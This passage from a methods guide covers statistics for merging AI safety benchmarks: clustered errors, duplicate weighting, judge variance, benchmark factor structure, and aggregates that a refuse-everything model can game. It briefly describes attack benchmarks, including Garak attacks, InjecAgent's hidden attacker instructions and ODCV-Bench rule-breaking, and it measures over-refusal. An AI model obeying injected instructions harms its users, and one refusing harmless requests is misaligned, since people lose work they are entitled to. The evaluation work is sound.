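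Even a small correlation within groups can greatly increase the variance when the groups are large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that safety prompts often come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is again 3.4. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a more extreme example from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test whose 14 subjects average 859 questions each. The differences between two models' scores had a median correlation within subjects of 0.001, but with groups that large, this raises the variance by 86%.

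Whether grouping matters depends on what the error bar is for. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.74. Treating each model's 495 runs as independent made the typical interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. For performance on only those 99 problems, the same interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because it counted lasting differences in difficulty as random error. Similarly, an evaluator who cares only about A's 400 prompts can ignore how they are grouped, but grouping matters to most evaluators because they want to generalise to other requests.

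When a benchmark samples several responses per prompt, it can also be unclear whether a published rate counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. The prompt counts give a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but the card doesn't report how many responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

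### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

The design effect formula requires a value for $\rho$ and, in its simple form, groups of equal size. *Clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences, require neither. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended them for language-model tests whose questions come in related groups. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on prompt $i$ in group $c$ and $\bar{s}$ is the overall average, Miller's formula is equivalent to

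$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Bigl(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Bigr)^2}.$$

The evaluator adds up each group's deviations from the average, squares each total, and adds the squares. Squaring gives more weight to the large totals produced by prompts that fail together.

If X's eight unsafe responses on A include all five prompts in one group and one prompt in each of three others, the totals are 4.9 for the first group, 0.9 for each of the three, and −0.1 for each of the other 76. The squares add up to 27.2, so the standard error is $\sqrt{27.2}/400$, or 1.3 points. This agrees with the design effect, since the correlation in this arrangement is about 0.62. If the eight failures fell in eight different groups, the clustered standard error would be 0.67 points, close to the usual 0.7.

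Miller compared the two kinds of standard error using Anthropic models on three capability tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM asks the same maths questions in ten languages. The last two columns of the table below follow from squaring Miller's ratios.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE ÷ usual SE | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
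| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less independent evidence. The MGSM result implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a question in different languages. This suggests that a translated safety prompt adds less independent evidence than a new prompt but more than a copy, although safety prompts may behave differently because a model's safety training can be weaker in some languages.

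Anthropic advises grouping questions by the "unit of randomization", such as the passage in a reading test. In a safety dataset, this unit is usually whatever the makers wrote variations of, such as a base request or a template. The groups should be formed across the whole merged pool, because a prompt in one benchmark may paraphrase a prompt in another.

To compare two models on the same prompts, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's for each prompt and applies the clustered formula to the differences. If both models score worse on the same groups of prompts, much of the variation cancels.

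The *cluster bootstrap* is an alternative for scores that have no simple formula. It draws whole groups at random, with replacement, until it has as many groups as the original dataset. It then recalculates the score, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models against multi-turn attacks, uses a bootstrap clustered by behaviour for its average safety score across five test suites, which contain 3,738 dialogues. Its intervals for individual suites treat the dialogues as independent, so they may be too narrow if a suite tests one behaviour in several dialogues.

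### When the corrected error bars are still wrong

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) stresses that the standard method assumes known groups that are independent of one another, though prompts within a group can depend on one another in any way. Independence between groups often fails for safety prompts, because many datasets, including SORRY-Bench, combine a set of requests with a set of styles. Grouping by base prompt accounts for the similarity between versions of one request, but not between prompts written in the same cipher. A model that can't read the cipher will respond similarly to hundreds of prompts in different groups.

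The choice of groups can also change the conclusion. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* examined nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro. Four pairs were too close to separate when questions were ungrouped or grouped at random, five when they were grouped by subdivisions of the subjects, and all nine when they were grouped by difficulty. Difficulty is a doubtful basis for grouping, since grouping questions by how often models fail them probably builds correlation into the groups. An evaluator should therefore define the groups from the prompts and their history before looking at the scores.

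Having few groups is another problem, because each group provides only one total from which to estimate the variation. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests may then find significant differences far more often than they should. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test results for datasets of 3 to 100 questions and checked how often different intervals contained the true value. When the questions were grouped, clustered standard errors and an ordinary bootstrap both fell short of the stated confidence level on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate reached it at every size. The comparison favoured that model because the simulated data followed its assumptions. In further checks, however, Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones when the assumptions about performance were wrong.

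Many standard methods also work poorly when one group is much larger than the rest. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tests an extreme case in which companies are grouped by state of incorporation, which makes Delaware's group far larger than any other. Methods based on the *jackknife*, which leaves out one group at a time and measures how much the estimate changes, were much more reliable. A merged pool of benchmark prompts has a similarly oversized group if hundreds of its prompts share one template.

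For safety tests, the most common problem may be that failures are rare. In the example from A, one group contributes 24.0 of the 27.2 total used to calculate X's standard error. Without that group, X's rate would be 0.8% instead of 2%, and its standard error would be 0.4 points instead of 1.3. The bootstrap is no better here, because about 37% of its samples would omit that group. If X had no unsafe responses, both methods would give a standard error of zero.

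A perfect score on related prompts is much weaker evidence than a perfect score on the same number of independent prompts. Kaur calculates that a model with a true unsafe-response rate of 1% has only a 0.5% chance of passing 520 independent prompts without a failure. If those prompts formed 52 groups of ten that always passed or failed together, the chance would be 59%. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into a formula for an exact interval, because that sample size is an approximation based on variance and usually isn't a whole number. Kaur advises reporting the exact interval for the raw counts alongside one from a method that models the grouping, such as a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from group to group.

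### How much duplication cost FUSE

Counting each group of near-duplicates once leaves 162 of the 200 queries in FUSE. Jin and colleagues therefore concluded that an interval computed as if all 200 were independent is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{200/162}$, or 1.11.

The true factor could be larger, because their main results give every query equal weight and the groups differ greatly in size. For groups of sizes $m_1, m_2, \ldots$ the derivation above gives

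$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \Bigl(\frac{\sum_g m_g^2}{n} - 1\Bigr)\rho .$$

The fraction is the average group size across queries. It exceeds the average across groups because large groups contain more queries. FUSE has groups of 12, 9, 7 and 4 queries, four groups of three, two groups of two, and 152 queries each in a group of its own. The average size is 1.23 across groups but 2.43 across queries. If queries in a group always behave alike, the effective sample size is 82 and the interval is too narrow by a factor of 1.56. A factor of 1.11 would be right if the correlation were about 0.16, or if Jin and colleagues gave each group equal weight and its members always behaved alike.

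| Correlation within groups | Effective sample size, queries weighted equally | Effective sample size, groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 169 |
| 0.25 | 147 | 167 |
| 0.5 | 117 | 166 |
| 1 | 82 | 162 |

Weighting the groups equally keeps a large group of similar members from dominating the result, though it wastes some information if the members are unrelated. The last column hardly changes with the correlation, which helps because the evaluator rarely knows the correlation well.

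### Whether duplicates move the average

Jin and colleagues also state that duplication does not shift their averages "in expectation". If $r_g$ is the rate in group $g$ and $\bar{m}$ is the average group size, then

$$r_{\text{prompts equal}} - r_{\text{groups equal}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(m_g, r_g)}{\bar{m}},$$

where the covariance is taken over the groups. The two averages are the same if group size is unrelated to the model's rate. This is always true when all the groups are the same size, so X's rate on A's 80 groups of five is 2% either way. It is also true on average if chance alone determines which prompts get duplicated.

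The duplicates in FUSE all came from one source, so they were not a random selection. Claude Opus 4.5 also seems to have complied with every query in the ten duplicated groups, since its share of non-compliance rose to 28.4% when each group was counted once. If it treated each group as a unit and had a 28.4% chance of not complying, it would comply with all ten only about 4% of the time. This suggests that group size and compliance are related, but ten groups are too few to prove it. Removing the duplicates barely changed the order of the twelve models (rank correlation 0.99), so duplication affected the rates more than the ranking here.

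The ranking isn't always so stable. Suppose B's 150 prompts consist of ten groups of ten and 50 single prompts. X fails nine single prompts. Y fails every prompt in one group and two single prompts.

| Weighting of B | Rate, X | Rate, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt equal | 9 of 150 (6%) | 12 of 150 (8%) |
| Each group equal | 9 of 60 (15%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |

X looks safer than Y if every prompt counts equally, but Y looks much safer if every group counts equally. This is because Y has one serious weakness, which B happens to test ten times, while X has nine separate ones.

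Equal weight per prompt makes sense if a group's size reflects how common the request is, as it might in a sample of real conversations. In most benchmarks, group size reflects how many variations the makers wrote, so equal weight per group is usually easier to defend. But weighting by group makes the result depend on the similarity threshold, since merging two groups halves their combined weight. It also gives a single odd prompt as much influence as a dozen versions of a serious request. The evaluator should choose one weighting before seeing the scores, but report the results of both.

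### Clustering attack prompts by embedding

Groups of related prompts can also change a comparison between real models. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) uses text embeddings to find the groups and a Bayesian model to estimate how many there are. The method divides the prompts by cosine similarity many times, each time into a different number of groups, and assumes that all prompts in a group have the same chance of a successful attack. It then gives more weight to the groupings that better explain the observed results. The final attack success rate is an average in which every group counts equally.

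They tested it on four sets of attacks from Garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities:

| Attack | Prompts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| ANSI escape | 58 | The model outputs raw terminal control codes |
| Repeat | 36 | Told to repeat a string forever, the model drifts into other text |
| Latent injection | 64 | The model obeys an instruction hidden in a translation task |
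| JavaScript packages | 64 | The model writes code that needs non-existent packages |

The two models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, have different architectures, and each answered every prompt 25 times. Depending on the attack and the model, the number of prompts was 1.3 to 5.6 times the estimated number of independent groups. At the upper end, 58 prompts would provide only about ten independent pieces of evidence. The method also predicted results on held-out prompts with 4% to 73% less average error than methods that ignored the groups.

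On the ANSI attacks, the correction nearly eliminated the difference between the models. The simple average gave a success rate of 31% against Mamba and 21% against Pythia. With the embedding groups, the rates were 26% and 24%, and with human-labelled groups they were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. Duplication had therefore changed the average as well as the error bars. Llewellyn and colleagues say their method's scores closely track those from the human labels, but for Mamba on this attack the two differ by six points.

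The method's intervals describe only the groups of attacks in the dataset, so an evaluator who wants to generalise to new groups needs a wider interval. For Mamba on the ANSI attacks, the interval shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%, although the correction had reduced the number of independent pieces of evidence. It shrank because the model averages over the existing groups and doesn't account for the chance that the dataset's makers might have written different ones. With 25 responses per prompt, it can estimate the rate in each existing group precisely.

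The range of 1.3 to 5.6 comes from two small models and four narrow attacks, which Llewellyn and colleagues chose partly because they sometimes succeed. It may not apply to large commercial models or to ordinary harmful requests. Llewellyn and colleagues also measured how strongly the prompts in other benchmarks cluster, using the *Hopkins statistic*, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for tight clusters. The four Garak sets scored between 0.73 and 0.88, and the three parts of HarmBench scored between 0.61 and 0.66, so HarmBench's prompts are probably less redundant than the Garak attacks. But the statistic measures only how similar the prompts' text is. To find the design effect for a particular model, an evaluator still has to check how often related prompts fail together.

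## Checking whether the sources measure the same thing

A correct error bar shows how precisely a dataset measures something, but not whether two datasets measure the same thing. They may score the same response differently or test different behaviour. An evaluator should deal with scoring differences first, because a stricter judge raises the unsafe-response rate just as a less safe model does.

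### One set of responses, five judges

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much the scoring matters. They chose five benchmarks that take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies and separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer (the judge model with its instructions and scale). They then collected one response to every prompt from each of 13 open models and applied all five scorers to every response. The table shows the results for the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

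| Scorer taken from | Judge model | Scale | What the judge looks for | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Yes or no | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | 0 to 1 | A specific, convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Yes or no | An ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | 1 to 5 | Compliance that breaks policy | about 29% |
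| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Yes or no | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

The responses are identical in every row, so the range from 12% to 97% comes entirely from the scoring. Across the study, changing the scorer typically moved a model's rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points against 9.9. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

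The ForbiddenQuestions judge labels nearly everything unsafe, so it barely distinguishes between the models. Without it, the safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks under every combination of prompts and scorer, and Gemma-2 was always among the three safest. The models in the middle changed rank much more, and one fine-tuned for finance moved by as many as nine places out of 13.

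### The wording of the judge's instructions

Even a single judge model can give very different results when its instructions change. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 HarmBench prompts and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label them under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Most of the variation came from simple rewording. For example, one of the strictest versions addressed the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while a milder one used "senior AI safety evaluator".

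Messing (2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*) found that the wording of the judging prompt had almost no overall effect on AILuminate scores. Messing collected responses from four models to 36 of the benchmark's demonstration prompts, had three language models judge the 141 usable responses under several wordings, and then divided the variance of the average score among its causes.

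| Cause | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Some responses are worse than others | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| A wording affects some judges differently from others | 12.4% |
| A wording makes all judges stricter or more lenient | under 0.5% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Messing's data, a new wording changed different judges' ratings in different ways, and the changes mostly cancelled when averaged over judges. Zhang used only one judge, so there was no averaging to cancel the changes. Zhang's large swings also came mainly from copyright, which supplies a quarter of the HarmBench prompts. The harmful rate for copyright moved by 39.6 points between wordings, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. People disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a song lyric is harmful, so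 it isn't surprising that a judge's answer depends on the question's wording.

Judge effects also explain why a bigger benchmark is not always a more precise one. In simplified form, with $N$ responses and $M$ judges, the variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}\times\text{judge}}}{NM}.$$

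Adding prompts shrinks the first and third terms but leaves the second unchanged. Messing projects that using three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error on the AILuminate sample by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge with one wording. A design costing 120 times as much would cut it by only about another 5%.

These shares come from a small sample and describe Messing's three judges, not AILuminate's official score. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, also funded the work. Since version 1.2, the official benchmark has used a single judge trained by MLCommons. This makes the labels more consistent, but there are no other judges to average out its strictness.

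Averaging the verdicts of a panel of safety judges reduces the errors they make separately, but not the ones they share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such panels with human labels and reports several harmful behaviours on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

Judges agree much more closely on some labels than on others. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judge models from different families label responses from 21 open models. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-compliance rate was 0.11% by one judge's labels and 1.12% by the other's. Part of the gap may be statistical, since many models had harmful-compliance rates near zero, which left little variation to correlate. But refusals are also easier to recognise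 than harm, especially when a response mixes a disclaimer with some help.

### Harmonising the other differences

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and they must measure those quantities accurately. Comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another breaks the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that any reasonable medical study would do this, but find that jailbreak studies often make similar comparisons.

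The table lists the differences an evaluator should look for before averaging.

| Feature | How sources differ | How to harmonise | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Phrase search, classifier, language model | Rescore saved responses with one judge | The shared judge's own errors |
| Scale | Yes or no, 1 to 5, 0 to 1 | State a cutoff, or rescore | The cutoff discards severity |
| Response format | Free text, a verdict, tool calls | Keep formats apart and report unreadable outputs | No conversion exists |
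| Direction | A high score may be good or bad | Restate every score so that lower is better | Harm and over-refusal still differ in kind |
| Attempts | One response, or the worst of several | Rerun with the same number | Published totals can't be converted |
| Attack strength | Plain request, fixed jailbreak, tailored attack | Use the same attacks throughout, or separate the results | A tailored attack may suit one model |
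| System settings | System prompt, randomness, length limit | Rerun with the same settings | Deployed products may use others |

The number of attempts can make a very large difference. If every prompt has a 5% chance of an unsafe response each time, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

But a model that always fails on 5% of the prompts and never on the rest also has a single-attempt rate of 5%, and its ten-attempt rate is still 5%. An evaluator who has only the published single-attempt rate therefore can't work out the ten-attempt rate. Randomness settings also affect the comparison. When Chouldechova and colleagues made a model's output more random, its average success rate for single attempts stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, but the rates for individual prompts varied much more. Two benchmarks run at different settings could therefore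 match on single attempts and differ on repeated ones.

Response format matters most when a model fails to follow it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran 22 models on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data. The share of usable outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100%. Suppose a model with 38.7% usable outputs obeyed the attacker in a tenth of them. Reporting a rate of 10% would hide that its rate across all outputs could be anything from 3.9%, if all the unusable outputs were harmless, to 65%, if none were.

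Two safety scores can move in opposite directions even after their signs are set so that higher means safer. Many benchmarks count a refusal as safe and any other answer as unsafe, but a model can answer a harmful request harmlessly, for instance by explaining why a plan would hurt someone. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares a judge of harm with a judge of compliance on the same fine-tuned models, and finds more compliance than harm in all of them. During the training of the smallest model, with about a billion parameters, harmful responses became rarer while compliance rose, so the model became safer by the first measure and less safe by the second.

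### When to rescore with one judge

Rescoring makes sense when the sources are meant to measure the same behaviour and the evaluator has the full responses. It removes differences between judges without running the models under test again. It is less suitable when a benchmark's judge has information that a general judge lacks, such as a reference answer for each question or the final state of a simulated computer.

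Rescoring discards each dataset's own definition of harm. With a yes-or-no judge, for example, StrongREJECT scores no longer separate vague answers from detailed ones, as the benchmark was designed to do. The new rates also can't be compared with published ones, so the evaluator should report the original scores alongside them.

A shared judge doesn't affect every dataset equally either. Let $s$ be the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches and $f$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. If the true rate is $r$, the measured rate is

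$$r_{\text{measured}} = s\,r + f\,(1-r).$$

With $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 5%, a true rate of 2%, like model X's on dataset A, is measured as 6.7%, more than three times its true value. A true rate of 30%, like X's on D, is measured as 30.5%. If the judge makes the same errors on both models, the gap between X and Y on A shrinks only from 4 points to 3.4.

To check this, people need to label a random sample of responses from every dataset and every model, which gives estimates of $s$ and $f$. Solving the equation for $r$ then corrects the rate:

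$$r = \frac{r_{\text{measured}} - f}{s - f}.$$

The correction is fragile for safe models, because a small error in $f$ changes the result a lot when $r$ is close to zero. If the samples show that $s$ and $f$ vary widely across datasets, using one judge has not put the datasets on a common scale, and the evaluator should correct each dataset separately or not merge them.

### Whether similar names mean similar measurements

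Once the scoring matches, the remaining question is whether the datasets test the same behaviour. Psychologists have long asked this about tests of people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains their two main criteria using maths tests. *Convergent validity* means that a model that does well on one test of mathematical skill should also do well on another. *Discriminant validity* means that the scores should distinguish mathematical skill from other skills.

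Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied both criteria to harm categories. A category passed if different benchmarks ranked the 13 models more similarly on that harm than a single benchmark ranked them on different harms. Only four of the ten categories passed. Benchmarks tended to agree about concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not about privacy, political campaigning or hate. The analysis is exploratory because it covers so few models, but it is a reason not to average two "privacy" scores just because they share a name.

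Differences in prompt length may be part of the explanation. Bennion and colleagues suggest that datasets of short prompts probe specific weaknesses, while datasets of long prompts test how a model handles context. Whether a request invades someone's privacy often depends on context, so a one-line request and a page-long scenario may call for different kinds of judgement.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

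*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what safety benchmarks have in common. Two independent researchers and two at the UK AI Security Institute ran up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, with 5,255 prompts in all, and scored each benchmark with its own judge.

*Item response theory* comes from educational testing. It treats a model as a student, a prompt as an exam question, and the response that the benchmark rewards as a pass. The version they used gives the chance of a pass as

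$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the prompt's difficulty, and $a$ its *discrimination*, which determines how sharply the prompt separates able models from less able ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 88% of the time when $a$ is 2 but only 62% when $a$ is 0.5. "Ability" here just means a tendency to give the rewarded response. On a test of harmful requests that is usually a refusal, and on a test of over-refusal it is an answer.

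Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated eight abilities for each model, one per benchmark. They then used *factor analysis*, a method for finding a small number of underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between scores. Because this step required a valid score on every prompt, it included only 134 models.

If all eight benchmarks measured one thing, safety, one factor should be enough. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities and fitted badly, scoring 0.32 on a standard measure of misfit for which statisticians usually want a value below 0.06. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three factors group the benchmarks as follows.

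| Factor | Benchmark | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Language model |
| | SORRY-Bench | Fine-tuned language model |
| | AHB (harmful requests in altered styles) | Language model |
| | OR-Bench-Hard (over-refusal), in reverse | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Text-similarity model |
| | Do-Not-Answer | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Phrase search |
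| | Health-ORSC (health questions) | Phrase search |

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, so a model's position on one strongly predicts its position on the other. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77), because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Refusal strictness has almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) and a moderate one with contextual harm (0.65).

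The finding that one factor is too few looks solid, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reached it again when they fitted models directly to the individual prompts. It is less certain that there are three factors, because some of their criteria favoured two and none of the solutions fitted closely by the measure of misfit. They treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the factor names are only labels for groups of benchmarks that correlate. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but it falls under "truthfulness". AdvBench also tests refusal and is a source for both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but it falls under "contextual harm" with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks that used a phrase search as their judge, so this third factor may partly reflect the scoring.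 Repeating the analysis with one judge for all eight benchmarks would help to settle this.

The correlations also show which averages are coherent. Among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation is (0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67)/3, or −0.18. Models that score higher on the first two tend to score lower on the third, so a plain average offsets one against the other. If the evaluator reverses OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation rises to 0.78, and 25 well-chosen prompts reproduce the models' ranking almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79). But the reversed version rewards a model for refusing harmless requests, which makes the average a good measure of strictness but not of quality. Consistency alone is therefore not a reason to publish an average.

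### How much the result depends on the models

A correlation between benchmarks describes only the models tested. In line with Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal. But Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance in their 21 models, and concluded that the two are independent.

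That figure depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a small Hindi model, wrongly refused 40.7% of harmless requests and also complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The published rates for the other 20 models give a correlation of about −0.40, which is a moderate trade-off. The trade-off should be strong among competent models that differ mainly in caution, and weaker in a group that includes models with poor judgement in both directions.

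Wang and colleagues similarly found that, among the first seven agent models they tested, those better at refusing harmful tasks tended to be worse at recognising harmless ones, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. An evaluator who checks only a handful of models can easily find a correlation that is due to chance.

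### Four agent benchmarks that disagree

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* includes a test of whether agent benchmarks rank models in the same order. The researchers ran 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads. ODCV-Bench pressures the agent to meet a target by breaking rules.

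*Kendall's W* measures how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the models agree. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if models' good ranks on some benchmarks cancel their bad ranks on others. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four random rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, so the four benchmarks agreed slightly less than would be expected by chance.

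Individual models show the same pattern. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, with a score of 0.74, but the safest on AgentDojo, where 40% of attacks on it succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.06 on AgentHarm and was the safest on ODCV-Bench, but every attack on it in AgentDojo succeeded.

Eleven models are enough to rule out strong agreement but not to tell weak agreement from none. W is related to the average rank correlation $\bar{\rho}$ between pairs of benchmarks. With four benchmarks,

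$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{4W-1}{3}.$$

A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2. With 11 models, W must reach about 0.46, an average correlation of about 0.28, to be statistically significant. A true average correlation of 0.2 would therefore probably not have been detected. The uncertainty is even larger for a single pair of benchmarks, because two unrelated rankings of 11 models can easily show a correlation of 0.5 by chance.

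InjecAgent also contributed almost nothing, because ten of the 11 models had an attack success rate of exactly zero. The researchers had chosen the benchmark's stronger attacks because the weaker ones rarely worked. Any order among those ten models is arbitrary, so the result depends on how ties are handled. If tied models share the same rank, the published scores give a W of about 0.19. This is still below 0.25, so the conclusion holds, but it rests mainly on three benchmarks.

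Four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces ranked the models similarly (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.92), so noise is not the main explanation for the disagreement. AgentDojo measures something repeatable that the other benchmarks do not. Separate benchmarks can also agree when they test similar behaviour. AgentHarm and a set of jailbroken StrongREJECT prompts both test compliance with harmful requests. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the two, although with 19 models the plausible range ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

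### A model that refuses everything

The trade-off between harm and over-refusal creates a problem for averages. Suppose the evaluator adds a fifth dataset, E, to the invented suite. E contains 250 harmless requests that look harmful, and model X refuses 10% of them. If every dataset is scored from 0 to 100, with 100 as the best, the evaluator can compare X with a useless model that refuses every request.

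| Dataset | X | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 100 |
| B | 94 | 100 |
| C | 88 | 100 |
| D | 70 | 100 |
| E | 90 | 0 |
| Average of A to D | 87.5 | 100 |
| Average of A to E | 88 | 80 |

The useless model ranks first with a perfect score if E is left out. Including E lowers its score only to 80 out of 100, eight points behind X. A real model that wrongly refused a third of harmless requests would lose less than seven points.

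Adding more tests of harm makes this worse. With $k$ harm datasets and one over-refusal dataset, the useless model scores $100k/(k+1)$. If X keeps averaging 87.5 on harm, the useless model overtakes it at eight harm datasets, scoring 88.9 to X's 87.8. An evaluator could reach that point just by adding popular benchmarks, most of which test harm, without deciding that over-refusal mattered less.

Some published metrics have the same flaw. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

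$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 52.7%, which gives 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Evaluators can easily check an aggregate score before publishing it by calculating what a few trivial strategies would score, such as refusing everything, answering everything or always giving the same label. If any of these beats a real model, the evaluators should change the formula or stop combining those sources.

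### Merging, grouping or keeping scores apart

Correlation between two datasets is useful evidence about whether to merge them, but it isn't enough to decide. A road safety agency adds deaths of cyclists to deaths of drivers even if the two are unrelated across cities, because both are deaths and the total is meaningful. Similarly, a company can average the unsafe-response rates for fraud and self-harm if it has defined the mix of requests it cares about. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, by contrast, are strongly related, but a harmful answer and a wrongful refusal have no common unit, so combining them requires deciding how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful answer.

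Merging is reasonable when the sources address the same question, use the same unit, and were scored the same way. Datasets A, B and C qualify if one judge scored them all. Their true rates may still vary. Statistics such as tau-squared and I-squared describe that variation, but only after the evaluator has established that the rates are the same kind of quantity. If two sources are as closely related as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, including both gives extra weight to the behaviour they both measure.

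Merging within groups suits a suite that covers several behaviours. For the invented suite it would give three results:

| Model | Unsafe, plain requests (A to C) | Unsafe, jailbreaks (D) | Harmless requests refused (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.5% | 30% | 10% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Readers would not mistake either trivial model for a good one here. The groups should be based on the question and the content of the prompts, with correlations as a check. Groups based only on factor analysis could change when someone adds new models, which would make comparisons with earlier results unreliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting abilities separately where benchmarks diverge, and justifying the weights in any total.

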